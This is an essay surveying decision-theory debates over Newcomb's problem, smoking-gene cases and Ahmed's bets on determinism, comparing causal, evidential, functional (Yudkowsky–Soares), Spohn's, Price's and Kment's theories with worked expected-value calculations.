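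If the explaining-away principle discounts every correlation between an act and its own causes, it also implies that Suzie should raise her hand. Ahmed says that everyone he tried the example on, in seminars and pubs, preferred to lower it. Those who accept causal decision theory denied that it implies she should raise it.

Ahmed thinks it does, because of how causalists usually imagine acting differently. Following David Lewis, they keep the past the same until shortly before the act and then suppose a "small miracle", such as a neuron firing in violation of the laws of nature. Suzie can win $10 by raising her hand only if such a miracle happens. He concludes that she is betting against the laws while certain that they will hold.

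The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz isn't convinced. In *Fixing the Past and the Laws*, he points out that if the bookmaker settles the bet by watching her hand, her payoff depends on her act, so under causal decision theory she should lower her hand. A fair test has to make the payoff depend on the ancient state. To Schwarz, that version looks like Newcomb's problem, with the ancient state in place of the prediction, and raising her hand looks like the better choice. Ahmed's case depends on how obvious the answer seems, so it matters whether his audiences had that version in mind.

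Rejecting determinism doesn't get rid of the problem. Ahmed imagines laws that make some fact Q about the distant past 20% likely if Suzie raises her hand and 80% likely if she lowers it. Raising her hand wins $3 if Q is true and loses $1 otherwise, while lowering it wins $1 if Q is true and loses $3 otherwise. Raising is $2 better whether or not Q is true, so the causalist raises her hand. On average she loses 20 cents, while people who lower their hands gain 20 cents.

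### A bet on the laws

Ahmed's second case, from *Causal Decision Theory* (2013), is harder for a causalist to accept. Suzie is 99% sure that a deterministic theory D is true. She gets $1 for affirming D if it is true, or for denying it if it is false, so surely she should affirm it.

McNamara, in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, explains what Lewis's account implies if D is true. Suppose she affirms D. If she had denied it instead, a small miracle would have made D false, and she would still have won the dollar. Now suppose she denies D. If she had affirmed it instead, a small miracle would have made D false, and she would still have won nothing. So if D is true, affirming it has no advantage over denying it.

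We can calculate the result by letting p be her probability of affirming D, whether or not D is true, and assuming that a false theory would have stayed false:

- U(affirm) = 0.99p
- U(deny) = 0.99p + 0.01

Denying D is better by one cent, and that advantage comes entirely from her remaining doubt about D. It stays the same however confident she is that she will affirm D. She tells what she believes to be a lie because, if D is true, doing otherwise would have made it false.

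The philosopher Adam Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, proves that no theory in a very general class can both give the intuitive answer to this bet and take both boxes when the prediction is a fact about the past. Theories in this class value an option by averaging over its possible results, using the agent's probabilities on the supposition that she takes it. The class includes evidential decision theory and most forms of causal decision theory.

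Let H say that the state of the world in 1900, together with D, entails that she raises her hand now. Elga's first problem is the bet on D, with raising her hand as the way to affirm it. In the second, she gets a large prize if H is true and a small extra prize if she keeps her hand down. Her probabilities on each supposition are:

| | H and D | H without D | D without H | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
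| If she raises her hand | a | b | 0 | c |
| If she keeps it down | 0 | d | e | f |

The zeros mark contradictory combinations. If D is true and the past state leads to a raised hand, she can't keep it down.

In the first problem, raising her hand is better only if D is more likely to be true supposing she raises it than to be false supposing she keeps it down, so a > d + f. The second problem has the structure of Newcomb's problem, and a causalist keeps her hand down however small the extra prize is. Keeping it down is right only if H is no more likely when she raises her hand than when she doesn't, so a + b ≤ d. The first inequality implies that a > d and the second that a ≤ d, so no probabilities satisfy both.

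### What gives way when she imagines doing otherwise?

Schwarz had identified the source of the trouble in an earlier post, *Decision-making under determinism* (2014). An agent has no causal control over the past or the laws of nature. But if the laws are deterministic, they and the past together determine what she will do, so she can't hold both fixed and still imagine doing something else.

On Cian Dorr's account, as McNamara describes it, if Suzie had acted differently, the laws would still have held and the large-scale past would have been much the same, but its microscopic details would have been different. Affirming D is then worth 99 cents and denying it one cent. Suzie also lowers her hand in the first bet and wins her dollar. She could still take both boxes from an ordinary predictor, since a million dollars in a box is not a microscopic detail. Schwarz finds the verdict on the first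 bet hard to justify if causal decision theory is about what an act brings about, because nothing good happens as a result of Suzie lowering her hand.

Others remove the impossible results from the calculation. On Elga's description, Sandgren and Williamson's version, in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision* (2020), leaves out combinations of acts and causal hypotheses that the agent thinks the laws forbid. Suzie then compares losing $1 with winning $1. Ahmed had anticipated this kind of reply. He answered that causal decision theory is committed to all four results because it evaluates an act by what would happen if the agent did it, even if she isn't going to. Solomon goes further in *Causal decision theory's predetermination problem*, arguing that the expected value is undefined, because the reasoning for taking both boxes gives the impossible combinations some probability but we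 can't assign them a sensible value.

McNamara thinks the answer depends on context. Speakers can truly say of a man on a roof either "if he had jumped, he would have died" or "if he had jumped, there would have been a net", depending on what they hold fixed. McNamara builds this flexibility into causal decision theory so that someone who follows it takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem and wins Ahmed's bets. The danger is that we choose the context to get the answer we already wanted. Elga notes that defenders of such a theory must specify exactly how the decision determines what to hold fixed, and that this is hardest when one decision combines both kinds of bet.

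Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, leaves open what would have to be given up and questions a different assumption in Elga's proof, that the probabilities are the same in both problems. Fusco argues that an agent's probabilities change while she deliberates, because the prizes affect what she expects to do, and her expected act is evidence about the past.

In one of Fusco's examples, a predictor leaves $10 in Hoboken if it predicts that the agent will stay there, or $15 in Secaucus if it predicts that she will go. She starts out 75% sure that she will stay, which makes staying worth $7.50 and going worth $3.75. She therefore leans further towards staying, and ends up certain that the $10 is in Hoboken. In another problem, she starts with the same probabilities, but gets $20 if the predictor expected her to stay and an extra $5 if she goes. Going is $5 better whatever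 she expects, so she ends up certain that she will go. Fusco's own theory is more permissive. In the first problem, it would also let her go to Secaucus for the $15, since once she is nearly there she will be confident that the money is there too.

This weakens Elga's proof, and it helps with a simpler bet of McNamara's, which pays you $1 if the past and the laws determine that you accept it and loses you $1 if they don't. Accepting is worth 2x − 1, where x is the probability that you accept, so a causalist who talks herself into accepting will be glad she did. But in Ahmed's bet on the past, raising her hand is better by $9 at every value of x, so deliberation can't change the comparison. Fusco agrees that a causalist should treat a problem with this structure like Newcomb's.

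The bet on the laws is less clear. If a different act would have required a miracle, denying D is worth one cent more than affirming it, however sure Suzie becomes that she will affirm it. If the past would have been different instead, affirming D is worth much more. Fusco says that her approach doesn't have to settle whether the laws or the past would have been different. That seems right for the money in New Jersey, which depends on a prediction that neither option affects. But when the prize depends on the laws themselves, we need to know whether they would have held.

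Fusco attributes a more drastic reply to James Joyce. If D is true, one of Suzie's options is impossible for her, so she has no real decision to make and should attend only to the case in which D is false. In that case, denying D is the better option. This reply is consistent, but it means that a person who is 99% sure of a theory should answer a question about it by considering only the possibility that she is wrong.

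### Playing against an exact copy

Ahmed's cases involve odd bets about the distant past. Discounting also throws out links worth acting on in more familiar cases, where the act is correlated with the behavior of a person or a good enough imitation of one.

Leslie imagines sitting opposite a computer that models him so well that its screen looks like a mirror. He and the replica each have two buttons, marked CONFESS and DON'T, which give him the following minutes of freedom from prison:

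| | Replica confesses | Replica doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Leslie confesses | 1,000 | 1,001,000 |
| Leslie doesn't | 0 | 1,000,000 |

He has tested the replica by sticking out his tongue, waving his arms and making sudden movements towards one button, and it has always done the same. Confessing gains him 1,000 minutes whatever the replica does. But if r is the probability that the replica makes the same choice as he does, the evidential values are:

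- V(don't) = 1,000,000r
- V(confess) = 1,000r + 1,001,000(1 − r) = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000r

He should refuse to confess whenever r, the replica's reliability, is above 0.5005. If the replica fails 8% of the time, refusing is worth 920,000 minutes and confessing 81,000. If confessing gained only one extra minute instead of 1,000, r would only need to exceed 0.5000005.

David Lewis, whose 1979 paper inspired the example, accepted the comparison with Newcomb's problem but drew the opposite conclusion, that confessing is rational however alike the two prisoners are, because each will be better off confessing whatever the other does. Lewis thought that discounting the correlation loses nothing of value, since neither prisoner controls the other's choice. Leslie calls this conclusion "deplorable" because, in his view, anyone who acts on it gives up a million minutes to gain a thousand.

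Leslie says that he quasi-causes the replica's choice, just as he quasi-causes his double to throw a stone, and that the replica quasi-causes his choice too. Quasi-causation can also run backwards in time. In his version of Newcomb's problem, Professor Laplace has already watched a faster replica make its choice. Leslie thinks that his own choice quasi-causes the replica's earlier one, which then causes the professor to fill the box or leave it empty.

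To support this, he replaces the replica with an actor who tries to copy his every move. The same table applies, but confessing would now be foolish because the actor will probably confess too. This shows that having a better row in the table isn't enough to settle what to do. But it doesn't show that quasi-causing is as good as causing. The actor responds to him and the replica doesn't, and Lewis could say that this is why the two cases differ.

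The causalist's position also depends on what the prisoners care about. By refusing to confess, each gives up 1,000 minutes and causes the other to gain a million. Two causalists who cared about each other even slightly would both refuse. So Lewis and Leslie disagree only about a prisoner who, like his copy, cares mainly about himself.

Leslie applies the same idea to elections. If all the voters in his party were exactly like him, his staying in bed would guarantee that they all stayed in bed too. Real voters are only somewhat alike, but he thinks a slight tendency shared by millions could still make one vote quasi-responsible for hundreds. He admits that some of those votes will go to the other side.

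Leslie doesn't think that every reliable similarity lets an agent quasi-cause another person's act. Two people might each swallow twenty aspirins, one hoping for a cure and the other hoping to die, and neither quasi-causes the other's act, because their reasons differ. He also denies that an agent can quasi-cause the factors that make people alike. If a gene causes both smoking and a disease, a smoker may quasi-cause his identical twin to smoke, but he doesn't quasi-cause the twin to have the gene or to develop the disease.

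This lets Leslie take one box and still eat the chocolate. He explains quasi-causing by saying that if he were to act, his double would too. But when a gene fixes behavior perfectly, it is equally true that if the twin had not been going to smoke, he would not have had the gene. Leslie doesn't explain why the first conditional gives a reason to act and the second doesn't. His restriction also has an awkward result in Ahmed's bet on the past. The state of the world in 10 million BC helped cause Suzie's act, and no replica of her existed then. If she can't quasi-cause the causes of her own behavior, she has to discount the link between her hand and P, and she loses the dollar.

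## What separates a predictor from a gene?

Neither Leslie nor Drescher fully justified taking one box while still eating the chocolate, because in each problem an earlier state influences both the act and the outcome. Other philosophers either deny that the two problems differ or look for the difference elsewhere.

### Discounting both correlations

David Lewis and James Joyce see no relevant difference between a predictor and a gene. A choice can't change whether someone has the gene, or whether the million is in the box, however reliable the predictor is. Joyce argues that a one-boxer who has become rich must believe that she would have had the million whatever she did. He concludes, in a passage Price quotes, that she made a choice "that cost her $1,000". His reasoning would also imply that a healthy person who gave up smoking for fear of the gene missed the pleasure of smoking and gained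 nothing.

This answer doesn't need a test for telling the cases apart. Lewis didn't expect it to convert anyone, and called the debate "hopelessly deadlocked".

Price tries to settle the dispute by comparing Lewis's views on choice with his views on chance. In his example, God offers someone a free bet on a fair coin. A correct bet on heads pays $100, and a correct bet on tails pays $50. Going by the chances, betting on heads is worth $50 and betting on tails $25. Then Satan, who has a reliable crystal ball, reveals that when this person bets, the coin lands tails 99% of the time. Betting on heads is now worth $1 and betting on tails $49.50.

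Lewis accepted that evidence of this kind overrides the chances. He thought it an "obvious blunder" to give heads a probability of one half if a coin is fair but will land heads in 99 of its next 100 tosses. So he should let Satan's information override the 50% chance and bet on tails. But suppose the person may also decline to bet. Satan's information is then about what happens *if* she bets. Her act would bring that news, and Lewis's decision theory excludes such news. The only unconditional probability left is 50%, which favors heads. It is hard to believe that being allowed to turn down a free bet changes which bet is better.

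In another version, a coin tossed at midnight decides whether an opaque box will contain a million dollars, and Satan says that 99% of the time the coin favors people who take one box. The payoffs and evidential probabilities are the same as in Newcomb's problem. Lewis set aside agents who think they can foresee chance events and said he had "no firm views" about them. Price replies that this saves causal decision theory from defeat only by excluding the case.

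The criticism is fair when applied to Lewis's two positions together. It is a weaker objection to two-boxing in general, because an ordinary predictor works from a brain state that already existed, not from a crystal ball. A causal decision theorist can hold that state fixed without ignoring any information about the future.

### Counting both as evidence

Arif Ahmed also treats the two correlations alike, but he counts both as reasons. On his view, only the tickle defence makes the gene case look different. Schwarz defends causal decision theory in *On Functional Decision Theory*, but even he finds it convincing that a medical case would have to be highly unusual to pose a problem for evidentialists.

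The hardest case for Ahmed is an unusual one in which a gene influences the act without leaving any sign the agent can notice. His rule then implies that she should give up a harmless pleasure, as in the original chocolate example.

Price quotes a reply from Paul Horwich, another defender of evidential reasoning. Horwich says that cases in which we stipulate that nothing screens off the correlation are unrealistic "in exactly the same way as Newcomb's problem itself" and can't provide authoritative intuitions. If so, the evidentialist wouldn't have to explain the gene. But she also couldn't cite the intuition that a person should take one box in Newcomb's problem, which is a large part of her theory's appeal.

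### Choosing the output of a calculation

Eliezer Yudkowsky's answer is that a predictor has to go through a person's reasoning to work out what she will decide, whereas a gene doesn't go through her reasoning at all. He developed this idea as *timeless decision theory*, in which an agent chooses as if she were determining the result of the abstract calculation that her deliberation carries out. He and Nate Soares later developed it into *functional decision theory*.

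If two pocket calculators are both working out 678 × 987, the number on one display is excellent evidence about the number on the other, though neither calculator affects the other. They agree because the multiplication has only one right answer. Yudkowsky thinks that an agent and an accurate simulation of her are related in the same way, and that she should choose as if her decision determined the result everywhere the same computation runs, including in the simulation.

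To apply the theory, the agent treats her way of deciding as a function, which takes a description of the problem and returns an act. She then goes through four steps:

1. Add the function's output for this problem to the causal graph, as a variable of its own.
2. Draw arrows from it to whatever depends on it, including her own act and the result of any simulation of her.
3. Set the output to each option in turn, leave everything that doesn't depend on it alone, and calculate the expected value.
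4. Do the act with the highest value.

This applies Pearl's intervention to the output of her reasoning instead of to the act. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor simulates her, so the output influences both her act and the prediction. If equipment faults make the predictor wrong 1% of the time, setting the output to "one box" gives an expected $990,000 and setting it to "both" gives an expected $11,000, so she takes one box. In the chocolate example, the output influences whether she eats but not the pre-migraine state M, so she eats, as a causal decision theorist does.

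This test discounts the correlation with the gene because the gene helps to produce her reasoning, and keeps the correlation with the prediction because the simulation reproduces that reasoning. The test also requires her to know how the predictor works, because 99% accuracy doesn't show whether anyone simulated her.

### What happens if the function had answered differently?

Schwarz refereed a version of Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal and recommended major revisions. One of his objections is to the step where the agent sets the output. If functional decision theory recommends one box, then the claim that it recommends both boxes is mathematically false, like "7 + 5 = 13", yet the agent has to work out what would happen if that claim were true.

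In a proof by contradiction, mathematicians suppose something false and accept whatever follows, including absurdities. By that standard, if the theory recommended both boxes, the opaque box would be empty and would also contain a million dollars. Yudkowsky and Soares need a way to draw only the sensible conclusions, and they present this as the main open question for their theory. Schwarz adds that the agent's probabilities may no longer be coherent, because the agent is still certain of arithmetic that rules out what she is supposing. It is also unclear whether she should keep other things fixed, such as the theory's answers to other problems.

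He suggests she instead suppose that she is the kind of person who takes both boxes. That could have been true, and supposing it seems to preserve the distinction between the predictor and the gene. If she were a different kind of person, a predictor who examined her would have found something different, but she could still have had the same genes.

Another objection doesn't depend on these technicalities. Suppose a blackmailer will reveal a secret that would ruin his victim unless the victim pays $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, and the victim will never face blackmail again. Schwarz says that under functional decision theory, the victim should refuse, because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz finds this insane, since the victim is already being blackmailed.

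With a payment that small, the theory would recommend refusing only if the blackmailer almost never made mistakes. Suppose ruin costs $1,000,000, and blackmailers approach a fraction e of those who would refuse and 1 − e of those who would pay. Refusing costs $1,000,000e on average and paying costs $(1 − e), so refusing is better only if e is below about one in a million. But the objection holds for a larger demand. If the blackmailer wants $100,000 and e is 1%, refusers lose $10,000 on average and payers lose $99,000. Functional decision theory then recommends refusing, even to someone who has received the demand and will lose $900,000 more by refusing than by paying.

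Schwarz grants that agents like Yudkowsky and Soares's often do better on average across a whole population. He rejects this test because the averages include people who never faced the choice. He also thinks agents can get the benefit while following causal decision theory. Such an agent will deter blackmailers if she is too proud to give in, and will cooperate with her twin if she cares about her twin. If he were designing an agent for our world, he would change what it cares about rather than its decision theory.

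### The father's decision

Schwarz's Procreation case challenges the claim that shared reasoning creates a reason to act. A man is deciding whether to have children and knows that having them would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, his father might have had none, and the man might not exist. He would rather exist miserably than not exist, so Schwarz concludes that the theory tells him to have children.

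We can see how strong the connection has to be by giving a happy life without children a value of 100, a miserable life with them 40 and not existing 0. Let p be the probability that he wouldn't exist if the theory recommended against children. Then:

- If the theory recommends having children: 40
- If the theory recommends not having them: 100(1 − p)

He has children if p is above 0.6. He makes himself miserable, although he exists whatever he decides.

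One of Schwarz's readers objected that the case is inconsistent. The reader argued that if father and son must make the same choice, so must the grandfather, and every generation made itself miserable to secure an existence that only the previous generation could have prevented. Schwarz answered that he never assumed a perfect match between father and son. If the match is imperfect, nothing makes the case impossible.

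Procreation has the structure of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. The father's decision takes the place of the prediction, and the man can see that he exists, as the agent can see the million. He could avoid the misery by taking what he knows as given and considering only what his reasoning might still affect. But an agent who did the same in front of the transparent boxes would take both, which functional decision theory is supposed to prevent. Its supporters therefore have to accept the result in Procreation or find a difference between a father and a predictor.

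### Putting the decision into the graph

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn had supported taking both boxes since 1976, but came to find it "poor rationality that complains about the reward for irrationality". In *Reversing 30 Years of Discussion*, he tries to show, without any impossible suppositions, that causal decision theorists should take one box because their graphs leave something out.

His argument uses four graphs. In all of them, the choice and the prediction both influence the payoff.

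| Graph | Other arrows | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Standard | none | both boxes |
| 2. Standard with an extra arrow | choice → prediction | one box |
| 3. Decision added, with an earlier cause X | X → decision → choice, and X → prediction | both boxes |
| 4. Decision added as the common cause | decision → choice, and decision → prediction | one box |

Graph 1 is the usual picture. Like Pearl, Spohn allows no arrows into an act in a graph of this kind, so taking both boxes is better by $1,000.

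Everyone agrees that graph 2 would justify taking one box, but its arrow from the choice to the earlier prediction seems to mean that the choice influences the prediction. Spohn rejects backward causation, so he has to interpret the arrow differently.

He finds it by separating an act from the decision to do it. He takes a decision to be a whole state of beliefs and desires that ends in an intention, which can happen long before the act. In graph 3, which he takes from Ellery Eells, some earlier factor X influences both the decision and the prediction. Someone who knows her own decision state learns nothing more about X from her act, so she takes both boxes. In graph 4, the predictor responds to the decision itself. Deciding to take one box is then an ordinary cause of the million being there, and it comes before its effect.

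To calculate with graph 4, Spohn has to remove the decision and get back to a graph of acts and outcomes. When we delete a common cause, its two effects remain correlated, so the smaller graph needs an arrow between them. He usually draws it from the earlier effect to the later one, here from the prediction to the act. But choosing requires cutting every arrow into the act, including this one. If the decision's other effect came after the act, the arrow would run the other way and survive the cut. Spohn sees no reason why the timing should matter, because the decision causes its other effects in the same way whenever they occur. So he draws the arrow from the act in both cases. The result is graph 2, where the arrow stands for a common cause the graph no longer shows. With a 99% accurate predictor, the expected value is $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both.

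Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle makes this more plausible. A scientist will pay a woman $10,000 if a brain scanner finds at midnight that she intends to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make her ill for a few hours. She gets the money whether or not she later drinks, so at noon she will have no reason to drink. If she foresees this, it is hard to see how she could form the intention. Spohn answers that she should decide before midnight to drink, and that really deciding includes refusing to reconsider. On his account, the decision causes both the payment and the drinking, and the money is worth the illness.

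### Has she already decided?

In the toxin puzzle, the scientist asks for an early decision, but in Newcomb's problem the agent may first hear about the boxes when she is standing in front of them, long after the prediction. Spohn suggests that she was committed to taking one box all along, and that her deliberation reveals this. He compares her commitment to the belief that there are no polar bears in Africa, which most people have held for years without considering it. He admits this may be the weak part of his account. McCluskey's suggestion that Drescher's agent chose early has the same weakness, because someone who is still deliberating may not have decided yet.

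Graph 4 has a related difficulty. The decision screens off the choice from the prediction, just as a known craving screened off eating chocolate from M. Spohn also assumes that the agent knows her own decision state with certainty. If she used that knowledge, she would take both boxes. He leaves it out of the calculation because, he argues, it plays no part in producing the best act. That is reasonable if she is still making the decision. But the predictor could respond to her decision only if she made it earlier, and then she has less reason to ignore it.

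In Spohn's treatment of smoking, if a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, the case matches graph 3, and a person with the desire should smoke. If the desire itself causes cancer by some route that doesn't involve smoking, the case matches graph 4, and Spohn says the person shouldn't smoke, or even have the desire.

That second verdict is the hardest to accept. Suppose a craving for chocolate caused migraines, whether or not the person gave in to it. Someone who already had the craving would gain nothing by abstaining. Spohn can say that a rational person wouldn't have the craving, but people don't usually choose their cravings. His argument works for decisions because deciding is something the agent does.

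### Causes from the agent's point of view

Spohn changes the graph, whereas Price changes what an arrow in it means. Price starts from Lewis's account of chance. Lewis thought that we can't understand chance without saying how it should guide a person's expectations, and that nothing counts as chance unless it guides them in that way. Ned Hall strengthened the idea by treating chance as an expert on how to weigh evidence. An expert who knew about Satan's crystal ball wouldn't give tails a probability of 50%, so for Hall the chance isn't 50% either.

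Price proposes the same for causation. Roughly, an outcome B causally depends on an act A if an expert advising someone who is deliberating about A would use a different probability for B given A than for B alone. Causal claims are then advice about evidence, in a form convenient for choosing. If the expert tells the agent that one-boxing makes the million more likely from her point of view, then the million causally depends on her choice, even though the predictor acted first.

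This gives Price an answer to Joyce. A one-boxer doesn't have to admit that she would have had the million anyway, because on Price's view she would have had only $1,000 if she had taken both boxes. Someone who dislikes this use of "cause" may keep the ordinary one, but must then accept that causal beliefs aren't a good guide to action in strange cases, as Lewis accepted for chance. Price thinks she should take one box either way, and that the only mistake is to keep the ordinary meaning while insisting that causes must always guide choice.

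Price argues that a smoker makes a mistake about probability if she treats her choice as evidence of the gene, not that she can cause herself to lack it. A person who abstains on that evidence may be choosing sensibly given what she believes, but her belief is false. The tickle defence is the main support for this claim, and Price admits that a realistic medical case in which the act was still evidence of the condition from the agent's own point of view would undermine his proposal.

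### Assigning decision theories at random

Price also offers a test that a causal decision theorist could accept. The test is whether people who follow the evidential rule do better when each person's decision rule is determined at random. If they do, he thinks it is irrational not to follow that rule. If they don't, the correlation was never evidence for someone deciding what to do.

In the chocolate example, about 20% of people get migraines whichever rule they are assigned, as in the coin-toss trial. In Newcomb's problem, if the predictor remains 99% accurate, people assigned the evidential rule average $990,000 and those assigned the causal rule average $11,000. We can therefore use the test to distinguish the gene from the predictor without asking people about their motives.

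But the result depends on when we assign the rules. If the predictor scans people's brains on Monday and we assign the rules on Tuesday, the scans can't reveal the assignments. About half the people in each group find a million dollars in the opaque box, and those who take both boxes do better by $1,000. If we assign the rules on Sunday, the predictor can detect them, and Price's test favors one-boxing only in this case. A causal decision theorist will object that an agent already in front of the boxes is in the same position as someone assigned a rule on Tuesday. With a gene, we can't make the assignment earlier, because a person's genes are fixed before she adopts any decision rule.

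### Does it matter whether the past settles the choice?

In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Boris Kment asks whether the agent thinks that facts outside her influence already settle what she will do, a question the other theories don't address. He wants a theory on which she should take both boxes in some versions of Newcomb's problem and still choose the winning option in Ahmed's bets on determinism.

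He calls a fact *unaffected* if it isn't a result of the agent's decision. Without backward causation, the whole past and the laws of nature are unaffected. His theory requires an agent evaluating an option to hold the unaffected facts fixed, whatever they are, and to assume that they allow the option, since otherwise there is no possible outcome to evaluate.

The second requirement largely determines whether the evidential or the causal values apply. If she is certain that the unaffected facts settle her choice, then they allow her to take one box only if she is going to take one box. Assuming that they allow it therefore gives her as much information about the million as learning that she will do it, and the evidential values apply. If she is certain that the facts leave both options open, assuming that they allow one-boxing gives her no new information, so the causal values apply.

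If she is unsure, each option gets a weighted average:

U(A) = P(settled | A allowed) × V(A if settled) + P(open | A allowed) × U(A if open)

V is the evidential value, and the U on the right is the causal one. Suppose she gives a probability of 0.1 to the hypothesis that the facts settle her choice, thinks that she is equally likely to take one box or both, and gives the million a probability of 0.5. If the facts allow one-boxing, the probability that they settle her choice falls to 0.05 / 0.95, or about 0.053, because half the ways of settling it are ruled out. With a 99% accurate predictor:

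- U(one box) = 0.053 × $990,000 + 0.947 × $500,000 = about $525,800
- U(both boxes) = 0.053 × $11,000 + 0.947 × $501,000 = about $475,200

She takes one box, and with these figures she would do so whenever the probability that the facts settle her choice is above about 0.2%. Very few people could therefore be confident enough in their freedom to take both boxes.

Kment considers the objection that his theory gives too much weight to a small difference in chance. If the agent is certain that the past gives one of the options a chance of 0.9999 but doesn't settle the choice, taking one box is worth $500,000 and taking both is worth $501,000. If she becomes certain that the past settles the choice, the values jump to $990,000 and $11,000. Kment replies that they jump because her probability for the million, given that the facts allow one-boxing, rises from 0.5 to 0.99. This explains the jump,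 but it probably won't persuade someone who doubts that the difference between a chance of 0.9999 and a chance of 1 should matter so much.

The theory has a more awkward result in the chocolate example, which Kment doesn't discuss. Suppose the sufferer hasn't noticed any craving and the original figures hold whether or not determinism is true. If she is certain that earlier facts settle whether she eats, eating is worth −3 and abstaining −0.67, so she gives up chocolate. The two options have equal value when the probability that the facts settle her choice is about 0.47. On this theory, then, she should stop eating chocolate if a book persuades her of determinism, even though the book contains nothing about migraines. Like Ahmed, Kment can appeal to self-knowledge. If she knows that she has a craving, and the craving screens off M, she eats chocolate regardless of what she thinks about determinism.

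### A gene that the predictor reads

To combine the two cases, suppose half of all people carry a gene that influences how they reason about Newcomb's problem. Of the carriers, 99% reason their way to taking one box, and 99% of non-carriers reason their way to taking both. The predictor relies only on a cheek swab to test for the gene, and puts a million dollars in the opaque box if the person is a carrier.

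The payoffs and conditional probabilities are the same as in Newcomb's problem, so the evidential values favor taking one box. If the probability of having the gene is 0.5 whichever option the agent chooses, the causal values are $500,000 for taking one box and $501,000 for taking both.

The verdicts marked "stated" appear in the authors' own work or in accounts of it. We derived the others by applying the theories to the case.

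| | Smoking gene | Newcomb's problem | Gene that the predictor reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis and Joyce | smoke (stated) | both boxes (stated) | both boxes (inferred) |
| Ahmed | smoke, if she knows her desires (stated) | one box (stated) | one box, unless she knows how she reasons (inferred) |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | smoke (stated) | one box (stated) | both boxes (inferred) |
| Spohn | smoke (stated) | one box (stated) | both boxes (inferred) |
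| Price | smoke (stated) | one box (stated) | both boxes (inferred) |
| Kment | depends on whether she thinks the past settles her choice (inferred) | depends on the same belief (stated) | depends on the same belief (inferred) |

Lewis and Joyce have the easiest time, because the swab can't change what is in the box any more than a simulation could.

Ahmed's verdict depends on how much the agent notices, as it did with the lesion that changed how people reason. Suppose the gene works by making a particular argument for one-boxing seem convincing, and she realizes that the argument has convinced her. She is then 99% sure that she has the gene, whichever option she takes. Taking both boxes is worth $991,000 and taking one is worth $990,000, so under the evidential rule she should now take both.

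Functional decision theory recommends taking both boxes here, unlike in the original problem. If the agent's decision function had a different output, a simulation of her would have had a different result, but her cheek cells would have been the same. The predictor will be wrong about every carrier who follows this advice, and each of them will get $1,001,000. Its 99% record must have come from people who reason in some other way.

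The case fits Spohn's graph 3, with the gene as X. She could claim that she has been committed to one box all her life, but the predictor responds to something that helped produce that commitment, not to the commitment itself. Price's test gives the same answer. If we assign decision rules at random, half the people in each group have the gene, so those who take one box average $500,000 and those who take both average $501,000.

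So three theories that recommend taking one box in the original problem recommend taking both here, though the predictor is equally accurate and the payoffs are the same. Their recommendations differ according to whether the prediction depends on the agent's own deciding. For Kment, it makes no difference whether the predictor reads a gene or a brain. With the figures used above, the agent takes one box in either case unless she is almost certain that the past leaves her choice open.

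A predictor might use evidence that falls between a cheek swab and a simulation, such as a childhood personality test, an essay the agent wrote on free will, or last week's brain scan. The essay is partly a product of the reasoning she is about to use, and partly a product of whatever made her reason that way. Anyone who distinguishes reading a gene from reproducing someone's reasoning has to estimate how much of the predictor's success comes from each.

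With Newcomb's payoffs, the estimate hardly matters. Let s be the probability that the predictor reproduces her reasoning instead of reading a gene, and suppose that it is 99% accurate either way. If she keeps the first correlation and discounts the second:

- U(one box) = $990,000s + $500,000(1 − s)
- U(both boxes) = $11,000s + $501,000(1 − s)

Taking only the opaque box is better if s is above about 0.1%. If that box could hold only $10,000, s would have to be above about 10%.
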